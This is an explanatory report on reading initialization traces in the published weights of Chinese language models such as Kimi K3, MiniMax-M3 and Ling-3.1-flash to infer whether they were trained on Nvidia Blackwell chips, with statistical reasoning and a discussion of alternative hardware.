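The traces in Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro both indicate a chip with 152 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the number in a GB200 or GB300. Three other makers' models give the same result, including Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, but K3 is the only one of the six Chinese models that DePue checked on a physical GB200. The two Kimi models started from the same weights, so they count as a single piece of evidence about Moonshot's hardware. Kimi K2.7-Code, an older Moonshot model outside the six, provides separate evidence.

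### A new model and its update

Moonshot AI, a start-up whose investors include Alibaba, announced K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). Like DeepSeek's V4 models, K3 has a mixture-of-experts design. When Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

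K3's reading reflects a chip that Moonshot used for K3 itself. Moonshot could not have made K3 just by training its predecessor for longer, because K3 needed new starting weights for most or all of its blocks. It is about three times the size of K2.5, according to the company's announcement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, and it passes information between its layers differently. Moonshot also trained the part that handles images from scratch.

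K3.1-Pro followed on 23 October, and Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, eight days before DePue's report. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, the same number as K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Franzen (2026) rounds this to 3 trillion in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

### What 13 rows can establish

The strongest evidence for each Kimi model reaches at least 49 sigma, the lowest such figure for any of the six models. The weakest individual test that Unemployment Labs reports for any model reaches 20 sigma, while the best accidental match in the search should reach only about 8.

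According to Antipov, DePue recovered K3's seed, used it on a physical GB200 chip and reproduced all 13 of K3's surviving rows.

Thirteen rows is far fewer than the 469 DePue used for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but each row is long. K3 represents a token with 7,168 numbers, so one row of its input table holds 7,168 weights and 13 rows hold 93,184. A perfect correlation would score 305 sigma over 13 rows and 85 over one. Antipov doesn't name the table the rows came from. It was most likely the input table, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that, because a perfect correlation over 13 rows half as wide would still score 216.

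A wrong combination that reached 8 sigma by chance would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with the 13 rows together, or 0.09 with one row alone. If K3's rows survived anywhere near as well as those in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single row would be enough to rule out chance.

Ruling out chance confirms the seed, but the rows can identify the chip type only if they are far enough down the table. With 7,168 weights per row, a Hopper chip and a GB200 fill the first 37 rows identically, and a B200 and a GB200 fill the first 42 identically. K3's spare rows are probably well past those, because developers usually put spare rows near the end of the table, and a large language model's table tends to have more than 100,000 rows.

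The 13 rows share a seed and a layout and probably belong to the same table, so they are not 13 separate confirmations. If DePue had the wrong seed or thread count, they would almost certainly all have failed. More rows from the same table would add little to the case for Blackwell.

For Flash, Antipov gives correlations and a count of rows that matched bit for bit, but he gives neither for K3. The K3 test may therefore not have confirmed details such as the spread and the rounding, but identifying the chip type doesn't depend on them.

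The rows hold only about one in 30 million of K3's weights, and the GB200 test can't show what type of chip the rest began on. Moonshot must have divided a model this large among many chips, and some could have been another type. The test also can't distinguish a GB200 from a GB300 or rule out an AMD chip configured to use 152 of its processing units, though DePue considers the AMD possibility very unlikely for K3.

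A match on a GB200 is also little evidence of how many GB200s Moonshot had. K3's weights take up about 5.56 terabytes at 16-bit precision, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article by Tencent Tech. Each GB200 GPU has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, so about 30 of them could hold all the starting weights. That is less than half of one 72-GPU rack, whereas DePue's best estimate for the whole training run is 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs.

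### Why six models may mean five initializations

DePue suggested that K3.1-Pro might be K3 with further post-training, because the two models share a seed. Post-training comes after pre-training, the main training run on text. During post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and complete longer tasks.

The shared seed alone would not prove that the two models came from the same pre-training run. Some developers use one seed for everything, and two models of the same design, started separately with the same seed on the same type of chip, could have identical starting weights. But Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that "Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3", and Huxiu confirms that Moonshot did not repeat the pre-training.

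K3.1-Pro therefore carries K3's traces, somewhat altered by further training. If an unknown quirk in Moonshot's software had made K3 wrongly look like a Blackwell model, K3.1-Pro would wrongly look like one too. The six models come from five initializations, so DePue's estimates of training scale cover five runs and leave out K3.1-Pro.

The second reading is still a modest check on the method. DePue could test K3's seed and layout directly on K3.1-Pro, without searching trillions of combinations. In a single test, even a score of 5 or 6 sigma would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The agreement between the two readings also suggests that the traces can survive heavy post-training.

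The traces also appear to survive compression. Moonshot AI's public download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has the label "8-bit precision". An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so storing weights this way requires rounding them. Rounding would prevent exact matches in any block that Moonshot compressed, but it would barely change a correlation, because the rounding errors are small compared with the weights' typical size.

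The Blackwell trace in K3.1-Pro is at least as old as K3, so it can't show which chips Moonshot was using in the autumn of 2026. The company says it put substantially more computing power into post-training for K3.1-Pro, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work. None of that required new starting weights, so Moonshot could have done it all on Hopper chips, or on another company's chips, and the model would still read as 152 SMs.

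### From Hopper to Blackwell at Moonshot

Moonshot's earlier models give a better idea of when its hardware changed.

| Model | Released | SMs, from the weights | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code, most of the model | June 2026 | 132 | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 |
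| Kimi K2.7-Code, a small part | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

Moonshot disclosed that it used H800s for both K2 and K2.5. The disclosure is especially useful for K2.5, because the Hopper reading alone would not show whether Moonshot was still using Hopper chips or had used them only for older weights it built on.

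K2.7-Code, a programming model, came out six weeks before K3. Most of its weights are from the Hopper era, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. We would expect this if Moonshot had added something to an existing model. Developers do this fairly often, for example by attaching a small module that predicts several tokens ahead so the model can answer faster.

DePue needed a block of more than 303,104 weights to tell a B200 from a GB200. A block of that size is about 0.00003% of a model with roughly a trillion weights.

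The new part of K2.7-Code is stronger evidence than K3.1-Pro that Moonshot had Blackwell chips. K3.1-Pro repeats K3's initialization, but the new part of K2.7-Code has a different reading, so it must come from another initialization. An error specific to K3, such as a misidentified seed, would not explain it. DePue left K2.7-Code out of the six because most of it shows traces of Hopper chips instead. His count therefore omits a model that adds some evidence, while including K3.1-Pro, which adds little.

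The release dates don't support reading the table as a series of upgrades from Hopper to the B200 and then to the GB200. If K3's main training run took two to three months, as DePue assumes, Moonshot must have created its starting weights by mid-May 2026, and probably earlier, since post-training also takes time. It could have added the new part of K2.7-Code as late as June. Moonshot may well have used the GB200 or GB300 before the B200, or had both types at once.

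Like DeepSeek, Moonshot seems to have had access to both kinds of Blackwell system. The new part of K2.7-Code is small enough that a single GPU could have created it, so the B200 or B300 system could have been one rented server.

### What Moonshot disclosed about K3's hardware

According to the Tencent Tech article, Moonshot did not publish the type or number of chips it used to pre-train K3, the amount of text, or the total GPU hours. DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs therefore depends on an assumption about how much text K3 was trained on, which helps explain why his full range runs from 1,000 to 8,000.

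The company did mention several chips in other contexts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a test in which AI models had up to 24 hours to make pieces of GPU code run faster on Nvidia's H200 and on a chip from an unnamed vendor. A chart in the same post gives results from Nvidia's L20. When Moonshot released K3's weights, it reported that FlashKDA, its software for part of the model's calculation, processed prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as an existing alternative on Nvidia's H20.

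James (2026), in a Tom's Hardware article on K3's launch, concluded from disclosures like these that Moonshot was using Nvidia chips of the grade allowed for export, along with the unnamed vendor's. That was a fair reading in July, but none of the disclosures is about the chips that trained K3. The 24-hour test measured how well K3 could program. The H20 figure is for reading a prompt, which a model does when it is running, although Moonshot lists FlashKDA among the tools that supported K3's training.

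If Moonshot had created K3's starting weights with standard PyTorch on any of the Nvidia chips named in those tests, DePue would not have found a match at 152 SMs. The H200 has 132 SMs and the H20 has 78, while the L20 belongs to a family of chips that hold fewer threads per SM.

Tencent Tech guessed that Moonshot's resources were similar to DeepSeek's, with the equivalent of several thousand Hopper chips but probably no large deployment of GB200 NVL72 racks. DePue's reading does not rule this out, because about 30 GPUs could have held K3's starting weights. But if Moonshot had only a few GB200s and a large Hopper cluster, it is hard to see why it would have started its most important model on the GB200s. The guess therefore looks considerably weaker than it did before November.

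Moonshot described its computing power as "not ample" when it released K3. Yicai, the outlet that published 吕's article, had reported on 19 July that the company was suspending new consumer subscriptions for lack of computing power. The shortage is compatible with a sizeable Blackwell cluster, because a company with 2,000 or 3,000 GB200s could still be short of chips for its users three days after a popular launch.

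### The US government's account

More than three months before DePue's report, the US government accused Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. It said the company had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 29 July 2026).

DePue's evidence supports the part of this account about the type of chip. K3's starting weights match a Blackwell layout, and a real GB200 reproduced the rows that survived. According to Owen, White House adviser Michael Kratsios cited US intelligence for his accusation. DePue relied on the published weights, so the two sources are separate.

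His evidence can't show how Moonshot got access to Blackwell chips. A GB200 that Moonshot owned would leave the same numbers in the same positions as one it rented abroad, although the law may treat the two differently. The readings from K2.7-Code and K3 would fit equally well if Moonshot had bought both kinds of Blackwell system, rented both, or bought one and rented the other.

According to Ferreira's headline, Moonshot got around China's import controls as well as the US export controls. If so, the company had reason to avoid mentioning Blackwell in its publications, which officials in both Beijing and Washington could read. But a developer without any Blackwell chips would not have mentioned them either, so Moonshot's silence about K3's training hardware is poor evidence either way. The claims about purchases and foreign clouds still depend on the US government's word.

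## What was found in MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash?

The traces in MiniMax-M3 match a chip with 148 SMs, the number in a B200 or B300, and those in Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match one with 152, the number in a GB200 or GB300. About two months before each release, the same company had released a model whose traces match a Hopper chip. DePue reports no test of M3 or Ling-3.1-flash on a physical Blackwell chip, so the case for these two models depends on the statistical match and the comparison with each company's earlier model.

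### The two models

MiniMax released M3 in June 2026. The model has about 428 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for each token, according to MiniMax's model card. It accepts text, images and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

To handle inputs that long, MiniMax changed the attention step, in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. In ordinary attention, the computation grows with the square of the input's length. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation. A small added component, the index branch, scores blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 of them, so the main calculation covers at most 2,048 tokens however long the input is. In a test model with 109 billion weights, this cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 when the input was a million tokens long.

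Ant's AI team, InclusionAI, launched Ling-3.1-flash on 30 September 2026 with a two-week free trial, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026). Ant released the weights on 15 October. The model has 560 billion weights, of which about 25 billion are active for each token. It is about four and a half times the size of Ling-3.0-flash, which has 124 billion weights, with 5.1 billion active.

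### The strength of the matches

The strongest evidence for each model reaches at least 49 sigma. A correlation of 0.001 would be enough for that score if it held over about 2.4 billion weights, which is 0.6% of the weights in M3 or 0.4% of those in Ling-3.1-flash.

The weakest individual test that Unemployment Labs reports scored 20 sigma. If chance scores follow a bell curve, a score that high would come up by luck only about once in 10^88 attempts. DePue's search made trillions of attempts, so chance is not a serious explanation for either result. An error in his software, or weights that MiniMax or Ant reused from an older model, would be a more realistic concern.

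### From Hopper to Blackwell in two months

| Model | Released | SMs, from the weights | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | H100 SXM, H200 or H800 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

As with DeepSeek-V3, the earlier Hopper readings make it less likely that a quirk in the company's software produced a false Blackwell reading. The argument is stronger here because models the same company released two months apart probably share much of their software, whereas DeepSeek had 16 months between V3 and V4 to change its code.

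Ant released Ling-3.0-flash in August, after the first Blackwell models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, but it still reads as Hopper. This also helps to rule out an industry-wide cause for the change in the other three companies' readings between April and July, such as a new version of PyTorch that changed the thread count in early 2026. If that were the cause, Ant would have had to use an old version of PyTorch for Ling-3.0-flash and a new one for Ling-3.1-flash.

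The two-month gap probably makes the MiniMax comparison look stronger than it is. If MiniMax made M2.7 by training its earlier M2 model further, as the name suggests, M2.7's Hopper trace dates from when MiniMax started M2. In that case, the trace wouldn't show that MiniMax was still starting models on Hopper chips in 2026, and the company's software would have had more time to change before M3. This doubt applies less to Ling-3.0-flash, because Ant gave it a new attention design from the beginning of pre-training. Its Hopper trace is therefore more likely to reflect the chips Ant was using for that model.

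Neither comparison shows when a company first used Blackwell. DePue assumes that each of these training runs took two to three months. If so, Ant created Ling-3.1-flash's starting weights by the end of July. Ant offered Ling-3.0-flash as a free trial until 3 August and planned to release the weights afterwards. Ant therefore probably began its first known Blackwell model before it released the weights of its last known Hopper model. By the same reasoning, MiniMax created M3's starting weights in April, the month it released M2.7, or earlier.

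The companies may also have had Hopper and Blackwell chips at the same time and divided the work between them. Ling-3.1-flash uses almost five times as many weights per token as Ling-3.0-flash, so it needs almost five times the computation per token. Ant would have had good reason to train the larger model on its newest chips and the smaller one on Hopper. It could also have used Blackwell chips for months to run experiments, or to run finished models for customers, without leaving any trace in its published weights.

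### Did MiniMax and Ant start from new weights?

Nvidia's documentation describes M3's language component as "derived from MiniMax-M2.7", which seems to conflict with DePue's reading. If MiniMax had made M3 by continuing to train M2.7, most of M3 should carry Hopper traces.

MiniMax had a way to do this. The index branch adds only two tables of weights to each attention layer. Lai and colleagues tested it on a model they trained from scratch and on one they converted partway through training. The converted model had first trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with ordinary attention. After another 400 billion tokens with the new method, it performed about as well as a model that had used ordinary attention throughout. If MiniMax had converted M2.7 this way on Blackwell chips, the added tables could carry a Blackwell trace while the rest of the model carried a Hopper one. Kimi K2.7-Code seems to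 be a case of this kind.

Training from scratch is still the better explanation for M3. DePue described K2.7-Code as mixed, but listed M3 simply as a model that MiniMax started on a B200 or B300. MiniMax also wrote on the model card that M3 trained on a mixture of text, images and video "from the very first step", which would be an odd way to describe a text model that was later trained on images. Nvidia's documentation may mean only that M3's design follows M2.7's.

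If M3 was a conversion after all, MiniMax would still have needed at least one Blackwell chip to create the new tables, but we could infer much less from the reading about the main training run. DePue's estimate of 500 to 600 Blackwell GPUs for M3, within a range of 200 to 2,000, is for a full training run.

InclusionAI also links its new model to the previous one, writing on the *Ling-3.1-flash* model card that it "builds upon Ling-3.0-flash with improvements in architecture". Ling-3.1-flash can't be Ling-3.0-flash with more training, because it has 436 billion more weights. Developers can enlarge a model by copying its weights into new positions, but most of the copied weights would then come from a Hopper model. The simplest explanation is that Ant reused the design and much of the software, and created new starting weights.

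M3 and Ling-3.1-flash probably did not get their Blackwell traces from another company's published weights. Building on such weights could leave a trace even if the company never used a Blackwell chip, and DeepSeek's V4 models were available to download before MiniMax released M3, as Kimi K3 was two months before Ling-3.1-flash. But M3 and Ling-3.1-flash differ in size from all the earlier Blackwell models on DePue's list, and weights taken from one of those models should also match its seed. In his main findings, DePue notes a shared seed only for the two Kimi models. MiniMax also had little time for a full training run of M3 after DeepSeek's release in April.

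### What MiniMax and Ant disclosed about their hardware

MiniMax's model card gives M3's size and design but not the chip used to train it. Lai and colleagues don't name the training chip in the main text of their technical report either, although they used an H800 to test how fast the model runs. With the new method, the H800 read a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as with ordinary attention, and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax evidently had access to H800s, but if it had created M3's starting weights on them with standard PyTorch, the weights would indicate a chip with 132 SMs.

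The technical report suggests that MiniMax trained on Nvidia hardware of some kind. Lai and colleagues described code for the backward pass, which only training requires. They did so in terms of CTAs, Nvidia's name for groups of threads that work together. DeepSeek's account of V4 contains a similar clue, but neither clue shows whether the chips were Hopper or Blackwell, since both use CTAs.

One of the report's 17 authors gave Nvidia as their affiliation, so Nvidia staff worked with MiniMax on the attention method, which the two companies' engineers intended for a broad range of GPUs. The collaboration doesn't show that Nvidia knew which chips MiniMax had used to train M3.

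Ant's published tests also used Hopper chips. When it released Ling-3.1-flash's weights, it offered a way to compress most of the experts to 4-bit numbers, according to 凤凰网科技's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026). This saved memory by reducing the weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes, so four Hopper GPUs could run the model instead of eight. The 4-bit format does not by itself show that Ant used Blackwell chips. Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic and Hopper does not, but a Hopper chip can store 4-bit weights and convert them before calculating. Ant aimed the tests at teams that wanted to run Ling-3.1-flash on their own servers, which may differ from the machines that trained it.

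DePue also lists no company statement about the older models, M2.7 and Ling-3.0-flash, like the ones that DeepSeek and Moonshot made about their H800s. For MiniMax and Ant, the Hopper and Blackwell readings are therefore both DePue's own. The method's record on 24 models with known hardware is a good reason to trust it, but it doesn't confirm these particular readings.

The earlier allegations that DePue cites also do not mention either company. The finding is therefore more surprising and has less support, but it is also harder to argue that he was looking for evidence to fit an existing accusation.

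### What a test on a physical chip would add

For M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, DePue compared the published weights only with layouts that he had calculated. He did not run PyTorch on a B200 or GB200 with the same seed to check whether the chip produces the same numbers.

DePue inferred the layouts in M3 and Ling-3.1-flash without using a chip. His physical tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 partly make up for this, because they show that standard PyTorch produces both layouts on real Blackwell chips.

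A physical test would mainly guard against mistakes in DePue's own software, because a chip running standard PyTorch would generate the numbers without his reconstruction code. One possible mistake is that he accidentally let the search use some of the weights meant for the held-out test, which would make that test too easy to pass. A small leak of this kind could hardly explain a match so far above chance, but a more basic programming error could affect even a score this high.

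Such a test would need the right software as well as the right chip. Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, cites PyTorch's warning that the same seed does not guarantee the same results across software versions or types of hardware. Reproducing M3's weights from its seed on a B200 would therefore be much more informative than failing to, since a failure might come from a different PyTorch version or a wrong guess about how MiniMax divided the model among its chips.

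Jones also reports that DePue's public code and weight samples cover five models, one of which is DeepSeek-V3, so they cover at most four of the six Blackwell models. Checking the others requires the full weights, which are public but take more work to process.

M3 would be easier to test for an exact match than Ling-3.1-flash. Nvidia's documentation lists a 16-bit version of M3, so if training left any of its rows unchanged, a tester could compare them bit for bit with a B200's output. Ling-3.1-flash takes up 534 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight, which means Ant stored most of the model as 8-bit numbers. A tester would have to find a block that Ant left at higher precision, round the chip's output the same way Ant did, or settle for a correlation.

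DePue has not tested or ruled out the possibility that a specially configured AMD chip produced the 148-SM and 152-SM layouts in either model.

Ant's next model, Ling-3.2-flash, may provide another check. Ant released it on 5 November, a week before DePue's report, and it also has 560 billion weights, according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026). If Ant made it by training Ling-3.1-flash further, the two should share a seed and a layout, as Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro do. If Ant started from new weights, Ling-3.2-flash could provide separate evidence about the company's hardware.

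## How strong is the evidence for each model, and could another chip explain it?

The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because its weights show both how many processing units the chip had and that Nvidia made it. The other five models also match a Blackwell layout far more closely than expected by chance, but an AMD chip with an unusual configuration could have produced the same layout.

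### Could the matches be luck?

Anyone who tries enough wrong combinations of seed and layout will eventually find one that fits fairly well. If the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve, the best of N should score about √(2 ln N) sigma. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, which gives about 7.7 sigma. Unemployment Labs gives the figure as about 8, which is slightly cautious, since the chance that any of 6 trillion wrong combinations reaches 8 sigma is roughly 1 in 270.

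Unemployment Labs' reported scores are all far above that. The lowest score on any single test is 20 sigma, and each model's best is at least 49 sigma.

The count of 6 trillion may not account for every choice DePue made, such as which rows to compare or how he assumed each developer had divided the weights among its chips. This hardly matters, because the best accidental score rises very slowly with the number of attempts. Repeating the whole search under a million different assumptions would have raised that score only from 7.7 to 9.3 sigma.

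It is also safe to assume that the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve. DePue compared the weights with pseudorandom numbers that his program generated without reference to the model. As long as those numbers behave like random draws, the scores will follow the curve very closely, whatever patterns the weights contain. This matters because trained weights are full of patterns, which produce misleadingly high scores in many statistical tests.

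To identify the chip, DePue also needed the winning layout to score much higher than other layouts with the same seed. There are far fewer of these, and with 1,400 wrong layouts the formula gives a best accidental score of only about 3.8 sigma. This applies only to weights beyond the threads' first pass, because all the layouts are the same within that pass. Jones reproduces a chart from DePue's report that compares the correlations for three models at different SM counts. The correlation peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

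Above about 10 sigma, luck is no longer a serious explanation, so a score of 1,385 sigma isn't 28 times as convincing as a score of 49. A higher score mostly means that more of the starting weights survived or that DePue compared more of them.

Sigma measures how surprising the match would be if the published weights had nothing to do with the reconstructed ones, not how likely it is that a Blackwell chip created them. If Ant Group had started Ling-3.1-flash on an AMD chip with the same layout as a GB200, DePue would have found essentially the same score. A programming error could also produce an enormous score. For example, a program that accidentally compared the published weights with themselves would report a perfect match for any model. DePue needed a different kind of test to rule out such errors.

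### Models with known hardware

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose hardware was already public, and his results matched the developers' statements every time.

Twenty-four correct answers in a row still leave room for some error. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting them all right. Even at that error rate, the chance of misreading all five of the separate initializations behind the six models would be about 1 in 40,000 if the errors were independent. But they might not be independent, because a flaw that affected only recent models, and all of them in the same way, could go undetected however many older models the method identified correctly.

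DePue could have looked up the hardware before he read each model, but knowing it would have given him little room to bias the result, deliberately or not. His search returns a seed and an SM count, and he could not have convinced himself that a count of 148 was 132.

In his main findings, he does not say how many of the 24 were Blackwell models, and he names only one, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its 152-SM reading fits Nvidia's disclosure that it used the GB200 for one phase of training, but that does not establish that Nvidia also created the starting weights on the GB200. Nvidia presumably did not use AMD chips to create them.

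The main worry about the six Chinese models is that DePue mistook some other chip for a Blackwell. Models from Hopper chips test for that error, because the method could have wrongly returned "Blackwell" for each one. The number of Blackwell models among the 24 matters less, because they test whether the method misses real Blackwell chips. The 24 would be a poor test of the AMD alternative, however, unless they included a model from an AMD chip set to use 148 or 152 units.

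DePue could not easily have made the sample much larger. Hugging Face examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform as of early May 2026 and found that developers rarely disclose their training hardware in full.

### Readings for other Chinese companies

The Hopper readings for Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun are a further check on the method. These five companies probably use much of the same public software as the four with Blackwell readings. If a recent change in that software made Hopper chips look like Blackwell chips, some of the five companies' models should have given Blackwell readings instead.

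These readings are weaker evidence that the five companies had no Blackwell chips. DePue described the models as the newest "we could read", which excludes any newer model whose weights the company kept private or in which the search found nothing. A company may also have built a model by training a previous one further, in which case the starting weights are older than the model.

DePue's reading of a model applies only to that model, not to all the hardware its developer uses. Zhipu's newest readable language model matches Hopper, but the company evidently uses other chips too. Hugging Face found that Zhipu was the only notable developer to have disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. In an analysis of 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, the research group Epoch AI (2026) quotes one in which Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips.

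The search found no strong match for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This result is better evidence about the method than about Meituan's chips, because a search prone to strong false matches could well have produced one here.

### The AMD alternative

The only alternative Unemployment Labs identifies is the MI300X, an AMD chip for AI work. PyTorch treats AMD's processing units, called compute units, much as it treats Nvidia's SMs. An MI300X has 304 compute units, each with room for 2,048 threads. With all of them in use, its thread count would be 622,592, about twice that of a Blackwell chip and too high to be mistaken for it.

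An owner can set AMD's MI300X to use only some of its compute units. With 148 units it has the same thread count as a B200, and with 152 it has the same thread count as a GB200. According to Owen, DePue tried this and confirmed that the AMD chip then produces the same layouts. An MI300X with 152 units would therefore place K3's starting weights where the GB200 did. DePue's test on a GB200 shows that a Blackwell chip could have created K3's surviving rows, but it doesn't rule out the AMD chip.

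DePue used tiny differences in arithmetic to tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's. These differences can appear when the software converts pseudorandom draws into numbers that follow a bell curve. The draws themselves are the same on any chip, because Philox generates them using whole numbers. The usual conversion, the Box–Muller method, requires a logarithm, a square root and a sine or cosine. A chip can't calculate most logarithms or cosines exactly, so it approximates them, and Nvidia's approximation may differ from AMD's in the last few digits.

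Most of these differences vanish when the developer stores the weights with fewer digits, as developers of large models usually do. Suppose the exact result is 0.0234500, and one chip gets 0.0234499 while the other gets 0.0234501. Rounded to three significant digits, these become 0.0234 and 0.0235, so the difference remains. If the exact result were 0.0234200, both chips' answers would round to 0.0234, and the stored weight would not show which chip made it. The test can therefore use only weights very close to a rounding boundary.

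DePue found 377 such weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Owen reports that 363 of them matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training or later processing had changed them slightly. If an AMD chip had created Flash's starting weights, most of the 377 should have matched AMD's result. Something would have had to change every one of them afterwards and move 363 to exactly the value an Nvidia chip would have given.

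This result is about as clear as this kind of test can produce. It shows that Nvidia made the chip, though probably not which generation it belonged to. The layout shows that the chip used 148 units, which alone would not identify the maker. Only the B200 and B300 plausibly fit both findings.

Rounding also depends on software, which could in principle confuse a test like this. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied why rounding errors differ between software and hardware setups, and logged the software versions for every experiment. If Flash's developers used a different version of Nvidia's math library than DePue did, they might have got slightly different digits. That could have made the result unclear, but a software difference would be very unlikely to produce 363 matches with Nvidia on an AMD chip.

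### Why AMD remains possible for the other five

The rounding test did not settle the question for the other five models. It works only on weights that training left unchanged down to the last stored digit, and a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that. If training shrinks a row by even 1%, the row still correlates almost perfectly with the original but loses the tiny differences between Nvidia and AMD.

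Kimi K3 may be a case of this. If the 377 useful weights in Flash came from the 469 rows that DePue tested on a B300, about one in 5,000 weights in those rows was useful. At the same rate, K3's 13 surviving rows would contain about 18 useful weights, which would probably have been enough to settle the matter if they had survived as well as Flash's. The most likely reason they didn't settle it is that K3's rows keep their pattern but not their exact values.

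DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for these five models because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. The developer would have had to leave half of each MI300X idle and choose, from about 300 possible settings, one that matches a Blackwell product. AMD could explain all the open cases only if this had happened in four separate initializations at four companies.

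His argument has two weaknesses, though neither makes AMD a likely explanation. The number 152 is less arbitrary than it looks, because AMD lets owners partition an MI300X into smaller logical chips, and each half of an evenly divided chip would have 152 units. Four of the five open models have that reading. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, has 148, and there is no similarly natural way to get that number from an MI300X. However, owners usually partition a chip to run several small jobs at once, and a developer starting a very large model has little reason to do so.

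The argument also depends on the developer having used the whole cluster to create the starting weights. About 30 GPUs could have held all of K3's starting weights, so a few AMD machines with an unusual setup of partitioned chips would have been enough. But Moonshot would then have had to start its largest model on those machines and move it elsewhere for training, with no obvious benefit.

Models can be trained on AMD chips. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights that the company trained from scratch on the MI300X and its successor, the MI325X. MiniMax-M3, the smallest of the five open models, has about 27 times as many weights.

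Evidence about the companies also points to Nvidia. The older models from all four match Hopper, so if the newer ones were trained on AMD chips, each company would have had to change suppliers and then make the new chips imitate Nvidia's next generation. DeepSeek and MiniMax described their training code in Nvidia's terms. For Moonshot, Ferreira reports a US government account that refers specifically to Blackwell systems. We have the least outside evidence of this kind for Ant Group.

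Even if an AMD chip explained the traces in one of these models, how the developer got the chip would still be in question, because the US also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

### Could it be some other chip?

DePue said he identified only one alternative, but others may exist. A Hopper chip can be ruled out because even Nvidia's complete Hopper design has only 144 SMs, so no setting could make one use 148 or 152.

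A Chinese chip is harder to exclude in principle, because some Chinese companies design chips to run software written for Nvidia's, and such a chip might follow PyTorch's placement rule. It would also need exactly the same thread count as the Nvidia chip. The B200's count is 303,104, which is 37 times 8,192. If the number of threads per unit is a power of two, as is common, the chip would need 37 units, 74, 148, and so on. To match the GB200's count, the number of units would have to be a multiple of 19.

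Another chip could explain the evidence only if the four companies would also use it to start training a leading model. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese chip would also have to match Nvidia's rounding.

A developer could also fake the trace on any computer by calculating the Blackwell layout and filling in the weights to match. But a Chinese company had no reason to plant evidence that it used restricted American chips, and DeepSeek had more reason to remove it. In February 2026, a senior US official said Washington believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of its use of American chips, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald. If DeepSeek did try, it left hundreds of rows of V4-Flash's starting weights in place, perhaps because nobody there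 knew the rows could identify a chip.

### Comparing the six models

| Model | Strongest evidence | Reproduced on a physical Blackwell chip | AMD ruled out | Company named the chip for an earlier model | Separate initialization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Probably 1,385 sigma | Yes, on a B300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | At least 49 sigma | Yes, on a GB200 | No | Yes | Yes |
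| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 49 sigma | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | At least 49 sigma | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ling-3.1-flash | At least 49 sigma | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | At least 49 sigma | No, but K3 was | No | Yes | No, shared with K3 |

In his executive summary, DePue singles out DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, writing that for these two "we also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips". He says Flash is the only model for which he has ruled out AMD chips as an explanation. The table supports both distinctions, so it would be fair to call the evidence for these two models especially strong, and clearly strongest for Flash.

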